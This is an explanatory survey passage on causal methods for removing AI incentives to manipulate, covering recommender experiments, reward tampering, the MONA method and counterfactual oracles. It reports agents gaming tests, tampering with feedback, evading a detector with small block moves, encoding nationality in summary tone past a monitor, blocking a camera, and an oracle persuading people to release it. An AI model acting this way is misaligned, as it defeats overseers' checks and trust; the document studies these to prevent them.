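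Another experiment tested an agent that takes a random action 10 percent of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. After an accidental push, the agent takes the short way. It averages 1.43 under the original reward and 0.9 under the corrected one. Taking the short way limits the loss, because the push subtracts 11 whichever way the agent goes, and the short way earns 10 instead of 1.

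A drawback of this flexibility is that the objective does not make the agent care about the person, although it stops the agent from using them as a means. After the accident, the person stays in the river in the agent's model whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to pull them out, even if their rescue would otherwise raise its reward.

The choice of baseline would matter if the person were about to walk away. If the baseline fixed the person's position at its present value, the agent would still take the long way. If the baseline were a policy of waiting, the agent would predict that the path was about to clear, wait one step, and then earn 10 without touching anybody.

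### What experiments cannot show

To use the objective outside a toy problem, designers need to estimate U_{a, Z_ā}, which combines the results of two different actions. For a single step this is possible in principle. If each variable has its own independent noise and the only arrow into Z that needs cutting comes directly from the action, the average is

Σ_z P(Z = z | do(ā)) × E[U | do(a), do(Z = z)].

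One experiment measures how Z is distributed under the default action. Another sets both the action and Z, then measures utility. Designers could run both experiments when Z is the person's position on the path, but not when Z is a user's preferences, because no experimenter can set those to a chosen value.

Over several steps, even unlimited experiments are usually not enough. Avin and colleagues prove that, when the noise terms are independent, experiments can determine a path-specific effect of X on Y if and only if the graph contains no "recanting witness". This is a variable W, other than X, with three paths:

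- a path from X to W that uses only kept arrows;
- a path from W to Y that uses only kept arrows;
- a path from W to Y that includes a cut arrow.

Such a variable has to take two values at once, one for each of its paths to Y. In the AZT example, pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. If the researcher cuts the arrow from antibiotics to survival, they need to know both whether a patient gets pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient would have got it without AZT. No experiment can show both. Headaches don't cause this problem because, in this model, they affect survival only through painkillers. A researcher can therefore determine the effect of AZT with the painkiller route cut.

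Farquhar and colleagues state this condition backwards, writing that experiments fail to determine the effect if and only if no such variable exists. Their example shows that they meant "if and only if such a variable exists". In it, the unprotected part of the state after the first action is a recanting witness because it affects reward directly and also affects the protected variable later.

Avin and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable by constructing two models that predict the same result for every experiment but give different path-specific effects. Their construction can be adapted to a recommender that chooses between default posts and new posts. Its users belong to three equally common types that nobody can tell apart, and the two models differ in which users stay on the site.

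| Type of user | Model 1, default posts | Model 1, new posts | Model 2, default posts | Model 2, new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | leaves | stays | stays | stays |
| B | stays | leaves | stays | leaves |
| C | stays | leaves | leaves | leaves |

In both models, two thirds of users stay if they see the default posts and one third stay if they see the new ones. Suppose that users who stay become interested in the site's topics, and that the recommender earns 1 for each user who stays or is interested. The designers protect users' interests, so the path-specific score of the new posts counts every user who would stay with the new posts or would have become interested with the default ones. This includes all three types in Model 1, for a score of 1, and all but type C in Model 2, for a score of 2/3. The default posts score 2/3 in both models. The recommender therefore prefers the new posts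 if Model 1 is correct and is indifferent if Model 2 is. Designers cannot determine by experiment which model is correct.

A simulator avoids this difficulty because it can run the same user twice. It stores the random numbers that represent the user, shows the default posts, then resets and shows the new posts. Each run provides one of the two values that the calculation needs. But the programmer had to build in Model 1, Model 2, or another model that fits the same data, so the simulator's definite answer depends on an assumption that experiments cannot check.

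Avin and colleagues note that if all the relationships in the model are linear, experiments are enough to estimate a path-specific effect, even with a recanting witness. Carey cites a method by Carroll and colleagues for inferring users' hidden preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour, and then estimating what they would have clicked if their preferences had been different.

Inaccurate estimates can lead the agent to choose poor actions, but they do not restore the incentive to manipulate. As long as the values given to Z do not depend on the candidate action, the agent cannot raise its score by changing Z, however wrong those values are.

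### Stable variables

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if actions not aimed at the protected variable are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable stable and compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet.

The person on the path is not especially stable. Suppose the agent can run the long way instead of walking. Running gets it there slightly earlier and earns 1.1 instead of 1, but half the time the agent knocks the person into the river as it passes. The agent's model keeps the person on the path whether it walks or runs, so it runs and does nothing to avoid knocking the person in, even though the agent gains nothing from the fall.

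Computer security has a similar distinction between accidents and attacks. Making a user type a command such as "Delete my_repo" prevents accidental deletion but does not stop someone who wants to delete the files, while a secret password helps prevent both accidental and deliberate deletion. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are protected against accidents but not against attacks, because these objectives remove the agent's incentive to manipulate those variables.

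A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but stability is much harder to show. An agent could damage by accident any variable that an attacker could damage on purpose, so no such variable is safe under every possible behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as an empirical matter of degree. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for the code that computes a reward, which designers can isolate from the rest of the system, and for political preferences, which already withstand competing attempts to influence them.

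The first of these seems more convincing than the second. An agent doing other work has little reason to touch isolated code, but a recommender affects its users' opinions through the same posts that earn its reward. Farquhar and colleagues themselves imagine that the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, might also radicalise them. The recommender would choose it only because it is interesting, but the user would become more radical just as reliably as if that had been the goal. The earlier assumptions for methods such as learning a reward function online also depend on stability, although Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody had acknowledged this before.

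### Influence without an incentive

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that an agent might act as though it had the incentive even when it doesn't. They respond to a recommender design proposed by Carey and colleagues, which would replace the reward for real clicks with a reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The new reward is a path-specific objective with a fixed value as its baseline.

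Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The game's algorithm can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon was responsible, and buys one. The protected variable is the player's ranking of the weapons.

In the first version, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that is just as good but costs more. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes the ranking. With the ranking held at its original value, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. Both matches therefore score the same under the objective, so the algorithm has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword, but the objective does not prevent it from doing so.

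In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill learned | Ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Favours the mace | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Original | 5 or 20? |

The algorithm has data only on the first two rows, but its objective depends on the third, which never happens. If it has learned that spending depends on the ranking, it predicts 5, and its objective does not favour the mace. If it has learned that spending depends on skill, it predicts 20 and matches the player with the mace. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. In the second case, the algorithm uses skill as a proxy for the ranking, and the counterfactual does not change its behaviour.

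More data might include a few players whose ranking stayed the same after a mace match, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these players could be very unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how powerful a weapon is and buys the mace because it looks good. The algorithm would then choose opponents for everybody based on how artists behave.

This objection is mainly about how the agent learns its causal model. If purchases depend on the ranking, an agent with the correct model scores the mace match at 5 and the objective works. But the designers have protected the wrong variable if purchases depend on skill, and they cannot tell from ordinary play data which is true. Experiments that teach players to use a mace without first defeating them would help, provided the lessons do not also change the ranking.

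One of the recommender's designers replied in the comments that an agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still influence it, and that the team had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were trying to manipulate the variable. He is right about the mace, since an agent that predicts spending from skill makes the same choice as one trying to change the ranking.

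Holtman, who designed the planner with separate learning and planning worlds, defended the method in the same discussion using the example of a site that suggests five posts in a row. Users follow a link to a cat post with probability 50 percent, and leave otherwise. They follow a first link to a panda post with probability 40 percent, but those who do become fond of pandas and are certain to follow the remaining panda links.

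| Posts suggested | Real expected clicks | Expected clicks with preferences held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent suggests pandas. An agent that ignores its influence on preferences suggests cats, and so forgoes a change in users' tastes that would raise its score later. But if users followed a first panda link with probability 60 percent, pandas would score 1.38 even with preferences held fixed. The second agent would then also suggest pandas and change users' tastes as a side effect. Holtman therefore prefers to say that the method suppresses an incentive rather than removes it. He also points out that if every available post changes opinions, no method of choosing among them can prevent that change.

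For the mobile game, Holtman suggests protecting the player's skill as well as the ranking. Designers can protect more variables, but each one leaves the algorithm less to optimize. He remarks that if they protect enough of them, they might as well pick opponents at random.

Armstrong's original version of utility indifference avoids the problem of proxies because its counterfactual concerns a random future event, such as a quantum measurement. Armstrong and Gorman point out that nothing the agent does or knows now carries information about that event, so nothing can serve as a proxy for it. Skills and opinions, however, are not independent of each other, because the same experiences shape both.

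### Penalties on change

A penalty for changing the protected variable would deal with some of these side effects. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, summarise the difference by saying that an agent with a penalty tries to avoid change, while an agent with a path-specific objective does not try to cause it. The table compares how this affects the choice of posts for the politics fans in two cases. In the original example, the fans would click on political posts 4 times if they stayed calm, and in the variant they would click 10 times. In both cases, sports posts get 5 clicks, and political posts make the fans angry and get 10.

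| Objective | Choice if calm fans click 4 times | Choice if calm fans click 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Political posts | Political posts |
| Path-specific, with sports posts as the default | Sports posts | Political posts |
| Clicks, minus 3 if the fan becomes angry | Political posts | Political posts |
| Clicks, minus 6 if the fan becomes angry | Sports posts | Sports posts |

The path-specific objective removes the choice that depends on anger without anyone deciding how bad anger is. In the variant, it permits anger because the clicks do not depend on it. A large enough penalty prevents anger in both cases, but designers have to find the right size, and a penalty of 3 is too small to change anything.

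A penalty also gives the recommender a reason to prevent changes in users' interests that they would welcome, whereas a path-specific objective lets those interests develop, as long as the recommender does not gain by steering them. Carey therefore recommends the path-specific objective when the concern is deliberate manipulation.

Penalties can be easier to measure, depending on what they compare. One kind compares each user's preferences with those the same user would have had under the baseline, and no one can observe both. But Carey notes that designers can instead compare the overall distribution of preferences under the agent's policy with the distribution under the baseline, and experiments can measure both. This second kind of penalty misses changes that cancel out. If a recommender turned half of the sports fans into politics fans and the same number of politics fans into sports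 fans, the distribution would stay the same.

Adding a penalty to a path-specific objective doesn't give designers the benefits of both methods. The agent scores its actions with the protected variable held at its baseline value, so it expects the penalty to be zero whatever it does. The penalty can have an effect only if the agent calculates it from the variable's real value, which restores a path from the action through the variable to utility and therefore an instrumental control incentive.

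### Who decides what to protect

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why designers might protect a variable instead of writing a reward for it:

- People may disagree about which values are better, or it may be wrong to rank them at all, as with political views.
- People may agree on a ranking but not trust the designers to describe it accurately.
- A reward may be impossible to enforce, as when the variable is the code that computes the reward. An agent that changes this code also removes the punishment for changing it.
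- The law may forbid influencing the variable deliberately, as with the market price of an asset.
- The variable may belong to another part of a larger system. For example, a second agent may use it to measure the first agent's performance, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

The last three reasons point to fairly definite variables, but the first two require a moral decision from designers, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is complicated. In their own recommender model, they protect users' preferences but not their loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. A designer who worries about compulsive use might protect loyalty too.

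Making this distinction also requires a causal graph that separates the protected variable from everything else, and a way to observe that variable. Neither is straightforward for beliefs and preferences. In the mobile game, protecting the ranking of weapons does little good if the designers leave out the skill that changes along with it.

The people who choose which causal paths count toward the objective may have a stake in that choice. Armstrong and Gorman observe that a company might be content for its algorithm to change users' opinions to get more clicks, while the users would object strongly. In the recommender example, protecting preferences loses the company 2.5 clicks per user, nearly a third of the total.

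## Experiments with learning systems

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users and the recommender picks an article for each. A user clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article. Users who click become more likely to come back, and all users grow slightly more interested in the type of article they are shown. The users' interests are the protected variable, while their loyalty to the site is unprotected.

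### Selecting recommenders by imputed interests

Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Many train in parallel, and every 10 steps the simulation replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, a procedure called population-based training. This selection creates the incentive to manipulate, because a recommender that has made its users' tastes more predictable gets more clicks and is copied more often. Farquhar and colleagues left the networks' own learning unchanged and edited only the scores used to select which networks survive.

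| Version | Interests that determine the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The users' real interests |
| Fixed value | The interests users had at the start |
| State baseline | Each user type's favourite topic gains a little at every step |
| Policy baseline | The interests that random recommendations would have produced |

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three edited versions ended with less drift in users' interests than ordinary training, with similar accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty drifted about as fast as with ordinary training, so the edit affected only the variable the designers had chosen to protect. The extra calculations added less than 15 percent to training time.

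The drift slowed but did not stop. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed the simulated users' interests, because they come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes their interests faster, since it repeatedly shows each type of user the same topic. Much of the remaining drift is therefore a side effect of recommending well, and editing the selection scores cannot remove it. The users' interests are not stable in the sense used in the previous section. The method would also be harder to use in practice than in the simulation, where the programmers wrote the rule for how interests change and could calculate the baselines from it.

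### Rotating learners between environments

The simulation came from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which used it to test a remedy called context swapping. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step each learner moves to a different copy. If a recommender makes one group of users more predictable, the benefit goes to the next recommender that serves them. In effect, the method protects the whole state of the environment, and the imputed value is the state another learner left behind.

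Krueger and colleagues first tried this on a small game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot see.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. The designers want a learner that maximises only its current reward, so it should defect, and simple learners did. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the learners often cooperated, because selection favoured those whose earlier actions had raised their reward on the final step. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with only 10 learners and selection after every step.

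Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed even without selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards. The cause is the confusion between conditioning and intervening. Suppose the learner alternates between phases of mostly cooperating and phases of mostly defecting, so that it repeats its last action 90 percent of the time. Its average reward is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 on steps where it cooperates and 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4 on steps where it defects. Cooperating looks better because it is evidence that the learner also cooperated on the previous step. Swapping breaks this correlation, since the previous action in the new copy was another learner's, and Krueger and colleagues found that swapping worked here too.

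Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison, it produced less drift than the other methods at first but more later. The constant change of users slowed the networks' learning, and a network that predicts badly does not keep showing people the same topic. But the variety also kept the networks from overfitting to one group of users, so they eventually became more accurate, which increased drift.

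Farquhar and colleagues also point to two flaws in the method as an intervention. A learner returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so the method weakens its incentive to change users there but does not remove it. The copies also diverge over time, so the imputed state no longer matches the situation in which the learner made its choice. A path-specific objective instead starts each comparison from the present state.

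### Learning how preferences shift

Outside a simulation, designers have to learn from data how users would have changed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The network infers each user's hidden preferences and predicts how they would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. It did this almost as well as a calculation using the simulation's true rules, though the designers had to assume they knew how preferences translate into choices.

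Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences they predict a new recommender would induce with "safe" ones, which are either the user's initial preferences or those the user would have developed with random recommendations. To measure the distance between the two, they take the items a user picks under the new recommender and subtract the engagement these items would get under the safe preferences from the engagement they get under the induced ones.

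This penalty is closer than most to a path-specific objective. In the earlier recommender example, political posts get 10 clicks from angry politics fans and would get 4 from calm ones, so the distance is 6. A recommender that maximises clicks minus this distance scores political posts at 10 − 6 = 4 and sports posts at 5, exactly as the path-specific objective does. The two can still differ when users choose among several items, because users' real preferences determine what they pick and so which items enter the calculation. They also differ if designers give the penalty a weight other than one.

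In the simulation, a recommender that optimised long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only immediate engagement did the same less strongly. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the long-term recommender was 35 percent worse than the short-term one, which was 40 percent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained and graded on the same kind of measure. The harm from the short-term recommender is more informative, because it shows that an agent can shift preferences a long way without planning to.

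### Protecting the reward process

The same approach can protect the program or the people that supply an agent's reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe a robot on a grid with one diamond and three rocks. It earns 1 for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. If the robot could rewrite its reward program so that rocks also earned 1, an ordinary agent would do so, bring in everything and collect 4. An agent that judges all future states by its current program would score that plan at 1 − 3 = −2, so it would fetch only the diamond, which scores 1.

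This frozen reward function is a path-specific objective with a fixed value as its baseline. Holtman's planner treats its input terminal the same way. A counterfactual reward function uses a policy baseline instead. If the user has yet to tell the robot which objects to collect, the robot follows the instruction the user would have given if the robot had followed a default policy, so it gains nothing by persuading the user to ask for rocks.

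Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to argue for these designs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, then ran what they believed were the first experiments with neural networks on tampering incentives. Their agent collects apples in a three-dimensional room. The distance between two blocks in the room represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block.

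In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It takes one, asks a supervisor how good the other is, and learns only from the answer. Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and pushing the block deserves 0, but a push adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it takes sees 1 for working and 10 for pushing. If a decoupled agent pushes half the time, the average bonus is 5 whichever action it asks about. On average it sees 6 for working and 5 for pushing, so it learns to work.

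The independent draw works like random assignment in a medical trial. Uesato and colleagues proved that the draw removes the incentive to tamper if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. The proof does not cover an action that raises only its own rating, such as persuading the supervisor that pushing blocks is good.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
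|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that 6 percent is roughly the rate of accidental collisions with the blocks. The detector reliably caught tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. This supports the argument of Soares and colleagues that an agent with an incentive to tamper will find a way to do it that its designers forgot to penalise.

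However, most of the improvement came from using approval feedback and ignoring future rewards, which together cut tampering from 78 percent to 18 percent with policy gradients. Decoupling cut it by another 12 points. Agents with approval feedback but no decoupling tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but did not go looking for one. The experiment also assumed an excellent supervisor, since the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards.

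### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, the one-step training method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2025, relies mainly on this short-sightedness. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be later. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where an agent can cheat by combining several steps. In the two environments that use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, both methods receive the same feedback.

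In the coding environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes the program. An evaluator scores whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem, and the program earns reward for each test it passes. The researchers told the model to write bad programs at first, to leave room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivially easy tests. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on held-out tests.

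In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached about that level. The ordinary agent exceeded it without alerting a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, because it had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one.

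To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality label on each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The hidden code did not seem to be a response to the monitor, since the ordinary agent still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

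The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped. The more steps the agent optimised over, the more often it blocked the camera. Noise in the overseer's estimates made the agent less competent, though even with a lot of noise some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. MONA also retrained an agent that always cheated at the start, in about as many steps as it took to train a new one, so it can remove learned cheating as well as prevent it.

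### How far MONA is a causal intervention

A path-specific objective cuts only the paths through one protected variable, whereas MONA cuts every path from the present action to later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's forecast. Designers therefore do not need to list what the agent might manipulate, or to model what would have happened under a default action. In the loan environment, they did not have to foresee that an agent could use tone as a code. But the agent also gets no direct credit for the good consequences of its actions, and relies on the overseer to predict them.

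This limits the agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the overseer's estimates equal the future reward the expert would obtain. But the agent has no reason to learn a strategy whose value nobody can foresee. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until they saw how the game went. They propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check, and do not recommend it for present systems, where developers can still catch most cheating by monitoring.

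MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the coding environment, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, gave no clear result because the ordinary agents never settled on a way to collude.

The forecast must not depend on what the action causes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by replacing the overseer in the loan environment with a frozen copy of the language model. They had the copy decide on the loan using the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality in its decisions. The imputed values in a path-specific objective must also not depend on what the action causes.

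The overseer has many options between relying on a person's forecast and waiting for the real outcome, such as consulting a prediction market or trying out the rest of the plan in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect such methods to allow better performance but also more cheating, and they left it to others to measure the trade-off.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the ideal approval with two trained classifiers. One predicts whether an action leads to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts whether it leads to cheating. The agent's reward is the difference between the two predictions.

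| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team had released, and the last comes from Heath's own trial, which ran for 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating in that row means little, because an agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the harder task of blocking the camera first. Heath attributes the result to too little training. It is still unknown whether learned approval stays safe once the agent becomes competent.

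### Language models and their users

Beyond MONA and Heath's follow-up, few experiments from 2025 and 2026 train a system to ignore its influence on a protected variable. Ward and colleagues reported in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that a causal analysis of deception could help reduce it in reinforcement learning agents and language models. Most recent causal work on language models aims instead to stop rewards from depending on superficial features of an answer.

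*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes one such method. A language model rewrites an answer to make it worse in one important respect while changing as little else as possible. A reward model trained on these pairs learns which differences matter. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with answers that grow longer because length raises the reward. Under ordinary training, answers approached the maximum length. Correcting the reward with scrambled versions of the text kept them well below it, and the reward still improved. Both methods use interventions to make a reward more accurate, but they do not remove an incentive to influence a user, who could still reward a flattering answer for reasons unrelated to length or style.

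Defining the default action is part of the difficulty. A recommender's default can be another post, but a language model acts by writing text, and many different texts can amount to the same action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that counterfactuals about individual tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time, are therefore often inadequate. The researchers instead propose counterfactuals about high-level features of an action, and test them on text-based games and text generation. A designer could use such features to specify a default like "give the information without flattery", but would still need a way to predict what a user would then have believed.

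Researchers have made more progress in measuring manipulation than in training against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model. The experiments measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how people's beliefs and behavior changed when real stakes depended on their decisions. Running the same evaluation on two versions of a model, trained with and without users' beliefs as a protected variable, would show how much of the manipulation comes from the incentive and how much is a side effect.

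## Counterfactual oracles

An AI system that only answers questions, called an oracle, has fewer ways to manipulate people than one that acts on the world directly, but people still act on its answers. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can gain by making self-fulfilling ones. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors and customers may desert the company and cause the bankruptcy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing this incentive by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. In this design, the protected variable is what people learn from the oracle.

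### Reward only for unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities. In their model, at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from its computer, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle gives that answer whatever the question. A counterfactual oracle works differently:

1. A user asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
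2. The oracle gives an answer o, which a sealed system stores.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability p, to hide the answer from everybody. This is an erasure event.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and pays the reward.

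The automated system uses a proper scoring rule, which is a formula S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common one is −(F − o)². If F has mean μ and variance σ², the expected score is −σ² − (μ − o)², which is highest at o = μ. More generally, any smooth, strictly convex function g gives a proper scoring rule

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

The slope of its expected value is (μ − o) × g″(o), which is positive when o is below μ and negative when o is above it.

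A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent manipulation if people read the answer, because the oracle can then change F's mean μ and variance σ². In the counterfactual design, the expected reward is p × E[S(F, o) | erasure]. The oracle can't affect the erasure probability p, and after an erasure its answer can't affect F. Its best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle gets no extra reward, because people see it only after the reward is final.

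### Why conditioning is safe here

Conditioning on an unpressed shutdown button rewards manipulation because the agent can choose in which futures the button stays unpressed. An oracle can't influence the random draw that determines whether an erasure happens. Learning that an erasure has happened also reveals nothing about the other causes of F, so E(F | erasure) equals E(F | do(erasure)). Taylor's hidden die relies on the same fact.

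Conditional and interventional probabilities would differ if the system scored only the reports people happened not to read. If users skipped the oracle's reports in busy quarters, when profits are high, the scored reports would come mostly from those quarters, and the oracle would learn to forecast profits that are too high. It could also choose when to be scored by making some reports so dull that people skipped them.

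The counterfactual oracle does not need a false belief, because it gets no reward when people read its answer. It can correctly predict that they almost certainly will. Like the planners that make losing bets, it would accept poor odds on a bet that its answer will be erased, but it can't place bets.

However, the oracle must care only about its reward for the current question. An oracle that planned further ahead could give the same persuasive answer every time until somebody read it and released the oracle, and then collect its reward.

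### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If a forecast is public, investors and consumers respond to it, and the company earns 70 percent of its original profit plus 60 percent of the forecast.

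The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on them fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. When a company would have earned b, publishing b raises its profit to 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b. The average squared error on published forecasts therefore settles at about 19 if users ask about all 26 companies equally often.

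The table shows what happens to the company that would earn 6 without a forecast.

| Published forecast | Actual profit | Profit minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | −0.6 |

The self-confirming forecast x satisfies x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so it is 10.5. A forecaster that learned from published results would move towards 10.5, publishing 6, then 7.8, then 8.88 and so on.

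Each company has only one self-confirming forecast, but some questions have several. Rubi and Johannes give an example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* where announcing an 80 percent chance of some outcome makes the chance 80 percent, and announcing 30 percent makes it 30 percent. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second. So an oracle that maximises its score would announce 80 percent and make the outcome likely, even if people would hate it. A counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because after an erasure the chance doesn't depend on its answer.

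### Questions that suit the design

A forecast of 6 that leads to a profit of 7.8 isn't much use to an investor who needs the exact figure. Investors can still use the forecasts to find out which company will earn most, because publishing them multiplies every profit by 1.3, which doesn't change the ranking. Counterfactual oracles also suit warnings and quantities that people can't change, such as tomorrow's weather. If an oracle forecasts 1,000 deaths from an epidemic and people respond by staying at home, the forecast turns out wrong, but they have learned from it what would have happened if they had done nothing.

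The automated system must also be able to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, so the users must commit to the test before they know whether they will see the answer. The design is therefore a poor way to choose one research project out of a thousand if people would fund only the project the oracle recommends, because after an erasure they would not know which one to fund and the system would have no result to score.

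The oracle can also name the most likely outcome and give its probability, o. If its score were −(F − o)², where F is 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 otherwise, the oracle could get a perfect score by naming an impossible outcome and giving it a probability of 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke prevent this by requiring g to be increasing. If g(o) = o², the oracle scores 2o − o² if the outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. Its average score is then 0.49 for naming an outcome with a probability of 0.7 and 0.04 for one with a probability of 0.2.

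### The cost of rare scores

With a small p, people can read nearly every answer, but the oracle learns slowly. Suppose p is 1 percent, and a company's profit varies around its average of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Estimating that average from n scored forecasts leaves a typical error of 2/√n. Reducing the error to 0.2 takes 100 scored forecasts, and therefore about 10,000 questions, or 27 years at one question a day. With p at 10 percent, it takes less than three years, but users lose about one answer in ten.

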